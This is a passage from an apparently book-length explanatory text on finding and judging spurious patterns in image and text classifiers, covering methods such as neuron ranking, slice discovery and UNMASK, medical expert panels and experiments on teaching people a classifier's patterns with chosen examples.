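The procedure starts with a network trained on images that have been deliberately altered to mislead it, which makes its neurons easier to interpret. For each class, a program picks the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contribute most to the class's score. People then judge whether each neuron responds to the object itself, to a separate object or to the background. In the last two cases, the neuron counts as spurious for that class. The score of an image x is the average, over the spurious neurons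 i of class c, of

(rᵢ(x) − μᵢ꜀) / σᵢ꜀

where rᵢ(x) is the neuron's activation, and μᵢ꜀ and σᵢ꜀ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps one highly variable neuron from dominating the score.

Wang and colleagues did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. They then tested 89 models on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images of each of these classes. Every model's accuracy was 10 to 30 per cent lower on the low-ranked images. The size of the drop varied more between classes than between models, so a ranking made with one network can be informative about others trained on the same data.

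Showing both ends of the ranking matters because the errors aren't always at the low end. In 15.7 per cent of the classes, models did worse when the spurious feature was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 per cent lower on the high-ranked images, which prominently showed the rest of the car. ImageNet has separate classes for cars, and the models presumably often chose one of those. Many such images contain several objects, so some of these errors may be due to the labels.

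When there are two labels, it helps to rank both classes by the same feature. Ranking fake hotel reviews by "chicago" separates fakes that mention the city from fakes that don't. Ranking genuine reviews by the same word puts the conflict cases, those that mention Chicago, at the top.

Each class takes little human labour, but the total adds up. Five workers judged each neuron, each looking at 15 pictures: the five images that activated it most, their heat maps, and versions altered to exaggerate what it responds to. The 3,840 pairs that earlier research had not covered required 19,200 judgements at ten cents each, or about $1,900. Wang and colleagues estimate that one person with a good interface needs 30 to 40 seconds per class, or about ten hours for all of ImageNet.

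The workers sometimes disagreed. For one neuron that mattered for "Alpine ibex", three thought it responded to something other than the animal and two thought it responded to the animal. They also judged only whether a neuron responded to the object itself, which does not settle whether the pattern would fail in use. Water is not part of an otter, for example, but it is still good evidence for one wherever most photographs of otters show them swimming.

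*Sebra* (2025) describes how to check a ranking of images in datasets with two known spurious features, one stronger than the other. Images with both features should come first, then those with only the stronger one, those with only the weaker one, and those with neither. If the right order is unknown, a different check is to train one model on the top of the ranking and another on the bottom. If the ranking is good, the model trained on the bottom does better on an unbiased test set.

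### When the top examples suggest the wrong meaning

Rankings and concept prototypes rely on people inferring what a neuron detects from the examples that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), shows how this inference can go wrong. The researchers fed sentences from several collections into BERT and looked at those that most strongly activated one neuron, number 221 in the last layer. In questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a bag. Someone who had seen the top sentences from only one collection would have had a clear and apparently well-supported idea of what the neuron detected.

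Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences from four collections without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, but also in 82 per cent of the sets that scored highest on a random combination of neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the randomly chosen sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

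Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together in its representation space, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. They add that each collection of sentences occupies its own region of this space, so the furthest sentences differ between collections. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a single meaning.

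The researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Wang and colleagues made a more limited check, using only ImageNet. For each pair of a class and a neuron, they took the fifth of the class's images that activated the neuron most and asked workers whether the heat maps marked the same thing in all of them. The workers confirmed 95.3 per cent of the pairs. This supports using the neurons to sort ImageNet photographs, but it doesn't show that the interpretations would hold for other kinds of images, such as medical scans.

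### Searching for groups with many errors

Slice discovery finds groups of similar images, called slices, that the classifier often gets wrong. A program runs the classifier on labelled images that were not used in training and represents each image's content as a list of numbers. It then clusters the images using both these numbers and the classifier's errors. A person looks at each slice and describes it, for example as "stop signs in snow".

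*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such descriptions are true. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the study covered five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where they thought the model did badly. Some groups came from the slice discovery programs Domino and PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors.

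To check a description, the researchers collected images that fit it and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that kind of object in general. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
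|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's slices led to a statistically significant increase in correct descriptions compared with randomly chosen errors. PlaneSpot's slices were about as easy to describe as Domino's, but half of the descriptions of PlaneSpot's slices were wrong.

How well a description fitted the slice was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60 per cent of descriptions were correct, compared with 61 per cent for all slices from the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs search for errors, so they may pick out the few snowy photographs that the model got wrong even if it does well on most snowy photographs. A person who sees 20 failures in the snow then concludes that snow causes them.

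People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two programs. For 30 per cent of the slices, all three descriptions differed.

Participants spent 30 to 55 minutes on the study, or roughly three to five minutes per group. To check the descriptions, the researchers also inspected candidate images by hand and labelled up to 40 matches for each description. This checking is essential before a slice goes into a set of examples. Johnson and colleagues propose tools that look for counter-evidence, such as snowy photographs that the model classifies correctly. Even a correct description doesn't establish a spurious pattern, since a model may fail on a group simply because its images are hard to classify.

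### Finding and naming spurious features automatically

Several methods from 2026 search for spurious features without using labels marking which images contain them. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) examine what would have to change inside a network to correct its errors. They cut images into patches and break the network's activations into about ten concepts per class. For each misclassified image, they calculate a small change to the activations that would move the network towards the right label, and record which concepts this change switches on or off.

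A concept's score for a class is the average of two numbers. The first is how often the correction adds the concept to images that the network wrongly left out of the class, minus how often it removes the concept from them. The second is how often the correction removes the concept from images that the network wrongly put into the class, minus how often it adds the concept to them. Suppose that correcting missed waterbirds adds "water background" 70 per cent of the time and never removes it, while correcting landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds removes it 50 per cent of the time and never adds it. The score is then (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. A concept that describes the bird itself should score lower, because a missed waterbird still looks like a waterbird.

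Tests of this method used three standard datasets with a known spurious feature: coloured digits, birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds), and celebrity faces (CelebA), where gender is correlated with hair colour. On Waterbirds, the patches that best represented concepts scoring above 0.55 were mostly background. The presence of these concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with background type, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, the corresponding correlations with gender were only 0.16 and 0.12. The method therefore worked better for a visible background than for an attribute spread over a whole face. It also needs misclassified images, and a person still has to look at the patches to name the concept.

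*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) names patterns directly. It studies models that score how well an image matches a text query, such as "person". Another model writes a caption for every image, and a language model extracts the things each caption mentions. The method then compares how often each thing appears in the highest-scoring images with how often it appears in the whole collection. It reports differences that remain clear when it repeatedly resamples the data.

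The captions may be wrong, but this matters less than one might expect. If the captions mention a thing in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't, then on average

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

Suppose that smiles appear in 50 per cent of the top images and 20 per cent of all images, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.1. The captions will mention smiles for 40 per cent of the top images and 22 per cent of all images, so the difference shrinks from 30 to 18 points but keeps its sign. The formula assumes that captions are equally reliable for the top images and the rest. It also can't help with patterns that captions never mention, which may well include faint watermarks and padding.

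Parent and colleagues tested the method on four collections: fashion products, faces, household scenes and emotional scenes. For one model, they used the named things to predict which images would score highest. On average, the prediction ranked a high-scoring image above another image 93 per cent of the time. They also repeated the search for "person" on a second collection of faces, and 14 of the 15 associations they could compare had the same direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend this kind of check. The method still finds only what is associated with a high score, which may differ from what the model uses.

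*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) works without data or access to the network's internals. A language model writes a short description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier gives the picture a probability for the chosen class. The language model then revises the description to raise that probability, and the program keeps the words that score best. The method did about as well on ImageNet, Waterbirds and CelebA as several methods that use a network's internals. Because the pictures are artificial, the resulting words are best used to search for real examples.

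### Dividing a small budget

Each suspected feature needs at least two examples in the set, a typical one that contains the feature and a conflict case. A budget of ten examples therefore covers at most five features. Features that affect many predictions or cause serious errors should come first.

Such a set overrepresents conflict cases. If they make up 2 per cent of the data but half the examples, people may conclude that the classifier fails far more often than it does. The designer can prevent this by stating how common each kind of case is and how accurate the classifier is on it.

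## Deciding whether a pattern is genuine or spurious

Clustering, ranking and automatic searches give a designer a list of candidate patterns, such as a source tag in the corner of horse photographs. Before showing a pattern to people, the designer has to decide whether to present it as something to learn or something to guard against. Three tests can help, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

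| Test | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the feature go with the label in the data? | Counts of each label with and without the feature |
| Use | Does the model rely on the feature? | The change in the model's output when someone removes the feature and leaves the rest alone |
| Transfer | Does the link hold where people will use the model? | Labelled examples from that setting |

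A pattern can pass one test and fail another. Otters and the water around them both pass the association test, for example, but a classifier may use only one of them. The word "minutes" passes the association and use tests but fails the transfer test in the Amazon reviews studied in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024). In reviews of automotive products, the word predicts praise because buyers write that something took five minutes to install, and a classifier trained on these reviews learns to use it. In reviews of pet products, it predicts complaints because buyers write that the product broke within minutes. The pattern is genuine for automotive products, but it would mislead anyone who applied the same classifier to pet products.

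### UNMASK, step by step

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the association and use tests for text classifiers. Its main experiments use BERT and RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pretraining, both trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier labels each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Earlier research found that classifiers trained on this task treat shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows, and words like "not" as a sign of contradiction.

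UNMASK starts by showing GPT-4o, a language model, batches of training examples without their labels. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. For example, one rule is true if the second sentence contains a word such as "no", "not" or "never", and another is true if the second sentence has more than 1.5 times as many words as the first. Because the rules are code, a program can find exactly where each one applies without further human judgement. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty rules. Of 625 candidates, 172 remained after repairs and the removal of duplicates.

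The association test then compares each rule with each label by means of an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the label when the rule is true) / (odds of the label when the rule is false)

When the second sentence contained a negation word, 53 per cent of pairs were contradictions, so the odds were 53 to 47, or about 1.13. The odds ratio was 2.86, so the odds without such a word were about 0.39. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would produce a link this strong. Among hundreds of rules, some would pass by luck, so the researchers apply a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. They also repeat the test on the 30 per cent of the 5,000 examples that they had set aside. Finally, they rank the surviving rules by how strong the link is, how much of the class each rule covers and how reliably it indicates the label, and keep the top ten.

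Even a replicated link can be based on very little data. The top-ranked rule applies when the first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no". Its odds ratio was 10.01, but the published percentages imply that it applied to only about six pairs in the repeat test, five of which were contradictions.

The next check uses conflict cases, such as pairs with a negation word that aren't contradictions. A model that relies on negation words should wrongly answer "contradiction" for these pairs more often than for pairs without one. All ten rules passed this check for both networks. The check needs no new examples, but it can't establish whether a model relies on the negation words themselves, because sentences with negation words may differ from other sentences in other ways that affect the model.

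To isolate the feature, GPT-4o edits the text as little as possible so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. The code checks whether the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks whether the label still fits. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback on what went wrong. A person audited 100 accepted edits, half from a second task, and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the feature.

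The last step measures how the edit changes the model's probability for the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

If removing "not" lowers a model's probability of "contradiction" from 0.80 to 0.72, the change in probability, Δp, is −0.08. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the model uses a feature if the average Δp is below −0.03 and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

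### What UNMASK confirmed

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Each network used the same patterns in all three of its training runs. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average shift for BERT, in points | BERT uses it? | RoBERTa uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
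| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence has a negation word | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| The first has "there", "is", "was" or "are", the second "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| The first has "always", "all" or "every", the second "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

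The fourth rule is the clearest example that a model may not use a pattern even when the pattern is associated with a label in the data. Its odds ratio is higher than that of negation words in general, and removing it affected BERT, but the RoBERTa run with published statistics showed no sign of an effect (p = 0.91). A designer who built a set of examples around this pattern for BERT could not reuse it for RoBERTa, even though both models were trained on the same data.

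Ravuru and Srivastava draw the same lesson from the "always" and "never" rule, but on weaker evidence. Only 27 distinct examples had acceptable edits, and they estimated that a test of that size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. The average shift for BERT was also larger than for two of the patterns they confirmed. It is therefore fairer to call the rule "not confirmed" than "not used", and designers should distinguish the two when reporting results.

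Positive verdicts also need some caution because the edit removed all the patterns that occurred in the same text together, so the shift can overstate the effect of any one of them. In the second task, recognising toxic online comments, the researchers also tried removing one pattern at a time. With this change, interjections such as exclamations no longer passed the test for BERT, though nine other patterns did.

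#### Sentiment words and insults

UNMASK found ten word patterns in each of two film-review collections, IMDB and SST-2, with odds ratios averaging about 5. A typical pattern was the presence of "stupid" or "terrible". Thirteen of the 20 patterns occurred often enough for the use test, and BERT did not respond to any of those 13, with average shifts below one percentage point.

The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on particular words of praise or criticism, but it may still use such words. An edit has to leave a negative review negative, so it can replace "terrible" with another critical word, and the rest of the review still expresses the same opinion. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, since such words express what the label measures. They tested only one network, trained once.

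Of the ten patterns in toxic comments, derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation had effects of 43 to 52 points. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, but a classifier that reacts to a mention of Muslims has learned a spurious pattern. UNMASK lists both as spurious because its formal definition covers any feature that changes the probability of a label. The use test can't separate them either, and the audit of the edits included only five for each pattern.

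#### What happened when the researchers reduced the reliance

If a model uses a spurious pattern, making it rely on that pattern less should improve its accuracy where the pattern fails. For sentence pairs, the researchers tested this transfer on HANS, a collection in which sentences can share most of their words without one following from the other. The method that worked best there combines the main network during training with a simple model that sees only the rules' outputs, so the network gains less from learning the same patterns. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent for BERT, which had relied on shared words, and from 74.5 to 78.6 per cent for RoBERTa. BERT lost no more than 1.2 points on ordinary MNLI sentences.

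For toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava divided the test data into 16 groups by label and by the identity mentioned, and measured accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst. Retraining only BERT's last layer on data balanced using the rules raised this worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, but lowered overall accuracy from 92.6 to 91.0 per cent. Earlier work that relied on hand-labelled groups had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1 per cent.

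They also applied the same retraining to the film-review patterns that had failed the use test. Accuracy fell slightly on IMDB, from 92.1 to 91.9 per cent, and also fell on two of three other opinion datasets. Running the use test first would have saved the effort. One run of UNMASK on sentence pairs cost under ten dollars in language-model fees, mostly for writing the edits. UNMASK's main limitation is that every pattern must be stated as a rule about the text, which excludes patterns of topic and style.

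### Words that seem to predict the wrong thing

Designers often have no labelled examples from the intended setting. A company may not yet have customers there, for example, or a hospital may have no confirmed diagnoses. The designer then has to judge whether there is a reason for the link and whether that reason would apply in the new setting. This is hardest for patterns that contradict common sense, as "chicago" does for many readers.

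Qu and colleagues studied such patterns in Amazon reviews from five product categories. For each category, they trained a linear classifier on 200,000 reviews and picked out words that predicted praise or complaint. Some words predicted the opposite of what their meaning suggests. "Problems" predicted praise, because satisfied buyers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" predicted complaints about automotive products, because buyers take a good fit for granted and mostly mention a bad one.

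To find these words automatically, the researchers asked a language model how likely each word was to be positive, and looked for words where its estimate disagreed with the classifier. The language model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with participants' ratings of 600 words. A designer could use the same comparison to list the patterns that will need an explanation.

In the main experiment, 300 people each judged four puzzling words. They said whether the word pointed to praise or complaint, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. There were six groups of 50, with different aids:

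- no aid
- a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing it
- common phrases containing it, sorted by sentiment, with sample reviews
- the chart together with the reviews
- the chart together with the phrases

Without any aid, people got the direction right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Only 25 per cent of their answers both had the right direction and accepted the word as strong evidence. The chart alone raised both figures, but people accepted the pattern without understanding it. They were no better at listing valid situations for the word than people with no aid, and they didn't find the chart more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than no aid.

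The reviews alone had nearly the opposite effect. People listed more valid situations but did not judge the direction significantly better. This is probably because they saw equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, which hid the imbalance that made the word predictive. Combining the chart with phrases or reviews worked best, and only the chart with phrases significantly improved all three measures of understanding. It therefore helps to state how often the word appears with each label alongside the examples that suggest why.

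The experiment can't show that these aids help people tell genuine patterns from spurious ones. Every word in it was a strong predictor whose removal made the classifier significantly less accurate, so the right answer to the last question was always yes. A pie chart of a spurious word would look just as convincing. A plausible explanation of why a word is predictive is also weak evidence that the pattern is genuine. In an earlier experiment that Qu and colleagues describe, researchers highlighted random words in reviews as predictive, and participants made up reasons why they would be.

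### Expert panels for medical images

In medicine, recognising the reason for a pattern may take more than one kind of knowledge. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) therefore assembled a panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and medical specialists. The panel examined classifiers for eight tasks that used chest X-rays or photographs of the retina or the outside of the eye.

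The researchers trained an image generator called StylEx to reproduce each picture while preserving the classifier's answer. The generator has many internal settings, each of which tends to control one visible attribute. A program turned each setting up and down and kept those that most often changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15. The panel then saw the same picture with more and with less of one attribute. They used these images instead of heat maps, which show where an important feature is but not what about it matters. A specialist described what had changed, and the whole group discussed why it might help the classifier.

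In a later summary with the same title, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) list the four verdicts the panel could give: a known association, a known one that needs statistical checking, a new one that deserves research, and one that probably reflects confounding or another bias. Confounding means that a third factor is linked to both the feature and the label. The easy cases included a cataract classifier that used the spoke-like streaks doctors look for and a classifier for abnormal chest X-rays that used an enlarged heart. One possibly new sign was a pale eyelid margin, which a classifier linked to poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel thought it might reflect a disease of the eyelid glands that is more common in people with diabetes.

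Other attributes looked confounded. Thicker eyeliner made one classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. Women wear more eyeliner and also tend to have lower haemoglobin. Consider a hypothetical sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, in which 10 per cent of the women and 2 per cent of the men have low haemoglobin, and half the women but none of the men wear eyeliner. If eyeliner makes no difference among women, 50 of the 500 wearers (10 per cent) have low haemoglobin, compared with 70 of the 1,500 other people (4.7 per cent). Among women alone, the link disappears, because the rate is 10 per cent with or without eyeliner.

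Eyeliner could still pass the transfer test in a clinic whose patients have similar makeup habits, and in that narrow sense the pattern would be genuine for the classifier. But it would not help a doctor who can already see that the patient is a woman. So whether a pattern is worth teaching depends on what the learner already knows and where they will apply it.

A different classifier associated a pale ring around the cornea with better blood sugar control. This was surprising, because the ring is more common in older people, whose blood sugar tends to be higher. Knowing how the data were collected helped the panel explain the link more than knowing about eyes did. The panel thought the photographs came from a screening programme that referred the sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were unusually healthy. If so, the link would probably not hold in a general clinic.

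Experts' first explanations can also be wrong. One classifier predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, partly from the position of the collarbones, which appear higher when staff take the X-ray at a hospital bed. Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates, so the expert panel expected high collarbones to make the classifier more likely to predict "Black", but they made it less likely. In this dataset, white patients made up a relatively larger share of the bedside X-rays, and Lang and Cole-Lewis report that counts by type of X-ray agreed with the direction of the pattern. X-ray technique could still explain the pattern, but the panel needed the data to correct its assumption about which patients had which kind of X-ray.

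Lang and colleagues stress that their method generates hypotheses and does not establish causes. The panel's sorting reflects informed opinion, which the study didn't test against later evidence. For some attributes, the experts could see that the picture had changed but could not describe or explain the change.

#### Two dermatologists working separately

A panel that reaches its verdict by discussion can draw on many kinds of expertise, but there is no way to tell from its verdict whether the members would have agreed without talking. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had two dermatologists independently examine how five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, tell melanoma, a deadly skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes.

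An image generator turned each photograph into two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The researchers adapted the generator to change only attributes that affected the classifier's output. Dermatologists viewed the pairs in random order, without information that might bias them. They said which picture looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences. The study covered thousands of generated images.

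The classifiers relied partly on signs that dermatologists use, such as the pigmentation of the mole or lesion, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture, two features that DeGrave and colleagues call potentially undesirable. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so it is unlikely to transfer. Skin texture could be a real but indirect sign, for instance if it reflects sun damage, and a designer would need to check it on patients from the intended setting. All five classifiers did poorly on the one collection of images known to be absent from their training data. This result doesn't show which patterns were responsible, since the collection also included rare diseases and a wider range of skin tones.

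### Making people name a new pattern

Experts can judge whether an attribute is genuine or spurious only after someone has put it into words. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used contrasting pictures to get ordinary people to name patterns nobody had described before. Their algorithm predicted from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge would jail that person before trial. The face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial traits psychologists had already studied explained only 22 per cent of the variation in the algorithm's predictions.

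Ludwig and Mullainathan started from one mug shot and changed it gradually to raise or lower the prediction. This gave them a pair of artificial faces that were as similar as possible in other respects. Showing people pairs of real faces with high and low predictions would have led them to notice many false patterns, because any two real faces differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the prediction.

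Online participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of detention. They were paid for accuracy and learned the right answer after each guess. At first they did only modestly better than chance, but they soon reached nearly 70 per cent accuracy. They then described the difference in their own words. Many of them, over 30 per cent according to a Bocconi University article on the study, said that one face looked better groomed. The researchers then generated new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a heavier or rounder face.

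Agreement among participants would not by itself show that they had named what the algorithm used. People readily find a theme in a coherent set of examples, as they did for random combinations of BERT's neurons. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare the danger to a Rorschach test, in which people project their own ideas onto inkblots. To guard against it, they left the naming to participants instead of interpreting the faces themselves. They also had other people rate real mug shots for grooming and heaviness, and checked that the ratings correlated with the algorithm's predictions and with judges' decisions.

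The best-groomed quarter of defendants were 5.5 percentage points less likely to be jailed than the worst-groomed quarter. For heavy faces, the difference was 7 points. Both are larger than the 4.8-point difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

This is good evidence of association and some evidence of use. The researchers leave open the further question of whether grooming influences judges. As a small step towards an answer, they asked participants to act as judges using mug shots altered at random. The participants were also more likely to detain people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced, but participants in an experiment may not decide as judges do.

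The study also shows that whether a pattern is genuine depends on what the label means. Grooming seems to predict what judges do, but that doesn't mean it predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime. The researchers tentatively attribute the face's influence to judicial error. If they are right, examples that taught trainee judges to imitate this pattern would pass on the error.

### Weighing the two errors

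When the evidence remains incomplete, the designer risks either teaching a spurious pattern as knowledge or discarding a genuine one because it looks strange. The right threshold depends on the costs. Let q be the probability that the pattern is genuine, B the benefit of teaching it if it is, and H the harm of teaching it if it isn't. Teaching it is worthwhile on average if

q × B > (1 − q) × H, or equivalently q > H / (B + H)

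If teaching a spurious pattern would do as much harm as teaching a genuine one would do good, the pattern only has to be more likely genuine than not. If the harm is four times the benefit, as it might be for a supposed sign of disease, the probability q that the pattern is genuine must exceed 80 per cent. Teaching a spurious pattern is often worse than leaving it in the model, because people apply what they have learned in settings where nobody will test it.

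People who discard patterns on instinct can also lose genuine predictors. Those who judged Amazon words unaided would have rejected or reversed three quarters of a set of genuine predictors. In the work on toxic comments, one method of reducing BERT's reliance on the UNMASK patterns scored 66.0 per cent on the worst group, against 69.3 per cent for the same method with a plain list of insults. The UNMASK version was more accurate for harmless comments that mentioned a minority, but it missed more of the toxic ones. A mention of a group doesn't make a comment toxic, yet it can help to identify an attack on that group. It is therefore better to investigate a strange pattern than to drop it because it looks strange.

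A designer who can't tell whether a pattern is genuine or spurious can show it and state its limits. For "minutes", the note beside the examples might read, "This word usually goes with praise for quick installation in reviews of car products, but with complaints in reviews of pet products." If nobody has checked the pattern in a second setting, the designer should state that in the note.

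## How much people learn from chosen examples

After choosing a set of examples and checking its patterns, a designer still needs to know whether people will learn from it. Lai and colleagues tested their hotel-review tutorials in three experiments, each with 480 people from Mechanical Turk. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data. Each participant judged 20 of the 320 reviews held out of the classifier's training set.

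### Tutorials without help afterwards

The first experiment tested whether people could study the patterns of a linear classifier and then apply them on their own. Lai and colleagues randomly assigned 80 people to each of six groups. One group had no training. Another read six guidelines. One guideline, for example, said that fake reviews dwell on matters outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, while genuine ones describe its layout. Three groups each studied ten reviews with the important words highlighted. The researchers picked the reviews at random for one of these groups, by submodular pick (SP-LIME) for another and by the spaced-repetition rule for the third. The last group read the guidelines before and after studying the ten spaced-repetition reviews.

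People's accuracy was about 60 per cent after the tutorials, compared with 86.3 per cent for the classifier. Every group with a tutorial did better than the group without one, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

| Tutorial | Significantly better than no training? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Yes | 0.007 |
| Guidelines | Yes | 0.018 |
| Guidelines and spaced-repetition examples | No | 0.10 |
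| SP-LIME examples | No | Not reported |
| Spaced-repetition examples | No | Not reported |

The researchers predicted that chosen examples would work better than random ones, that spaced repetition would work better than SP-LIME, and that adding guidelines would work best. The results supported none of these predictions. No two tutorials differed significantly, so the results don't show that random examples are better than chosen ones either. Which group people were in accounted for only 3.3 per cent of the variation in their accuracy.

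A later experiment on the same task found no benefit from a tutorial alone. In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022) had 100 people judge ten reviews, study ten others chosen by submodular pick, and then judge the first ten again. The average score was 5.49 out of 10 before the tutorial and 5.46 after. The design may have hidden some learning, because people could see their earlier answers the second time and may have been reluctant to change them.

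### What people took from the examples

Before their experiments, Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering graduate students to think aloud while they took a tutorial and judged 20 reviews. Seven of the 12 students who studied chosen examples relied on memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

All 12 students were confused about why particular words pointed to a fake or a genuine review, and they made up reasons to help them remember the words. Some of these reasons were good. One student worked out that suspicious reviews lacked specifics, which is close to one of the guidelines the student had not seen. Another had a theory about length, reasoning that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines.

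A memorised list of words is hard to apply because most reviews contain words of both kinds. In one genuine review that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used in a tutorial, the classifier counted "chicago", "hotel", "my" and "of" as signs of deception, and six words, including "floor" and "bathroom", as signs of truth. The classifier uses exact weights to decide, but a person who remembers only which side each word is on has no good way to weigh them against each other. The list is also useless for a review that contains none of the words, whereas someone who knows that people who invent hotel stays tend to be vague can still look for vagueness.

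People can also learn to use a pattern without being able to describe it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy curves. The AI's answer depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map marked that stretch. People practised on 20 curves with feedback and then judged 20 more without it. Among the 51 people who saw fully accurate heat maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two described none.

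Some of them may have struggled to describe an abstract shape in words. Even so, a good test score is weak evidence that a person knows which pattern they are using, and people can't easily question a pattern they can't identify.

### Help during the task

Lai and colleagues suspected that their tutorials had taught more than people could remember. In the second experiment, everyone took the tutorial that combined guidelines with spaced-repetition examples, and most people also received help while judging the 20 new reviews. The six groups received:

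- no help
- the ten most important words highlighted in shades of blue (unsigned highlights)
- the same words in red for "deceptive" or green for "genuine" (signed highlights)
- signed highlights and the classifier's answer
- all of that and the option to reread the guidelines
- all of that and a statement that the classifier was about 86 per cent accurate

Unsigned highlights made no significant difference to accuracy. Signed highlights raised it from about 60 to about 70 per cent, and none of the additions raised it significantly further. People who could see the classifier's answer could have scored about 86 per cent by always copying it, so they must often have rejected correct answers.

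Signed highlights can raise scores without teaching people anything about fake reviews. Because the classifier is linear, the balance of red and green words in a review largely reveals the classifier's answer. Some people in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiment used this shortcut. One, who got at least eight of ten reviews right, explained that a review was deceptive "if it has more red than green". Highlights shown without the classifier's answer raised the average score from 5.46 to 6.61 out of 10. Everyone had taken a tutorial first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the highlights would have worked as well without one.

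In the second experiment, 26 of the 320 people shown signed highlights did better than the classifier on their 20 reviews, compared with 2 of all 480 people in the first. Lai and colleagues saw this as a hopeful sign that people and AI together could outperform AI alone, but luck could account for the result. If a person who is right 70 per cent of the time and a classifier that is right 86.3 per cent of the time judge the same 20 reviews, and their errors are independent, the person will do better about 7 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed 8.1 per cent.

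### Which model people learn from

The third experiment gives the best evidence that chosen examples teach something useful. Lai and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation: the weights of the linear classifier, LIME attributions for the neural network BERT, and BERT's attention weights. Each person was assigned one kind. Within each group, half took a spaced-repetition tutorial built from that kind of explanation, and half had no training. Everyone then judged new reviews with highlights from their assigned kind of explanation.

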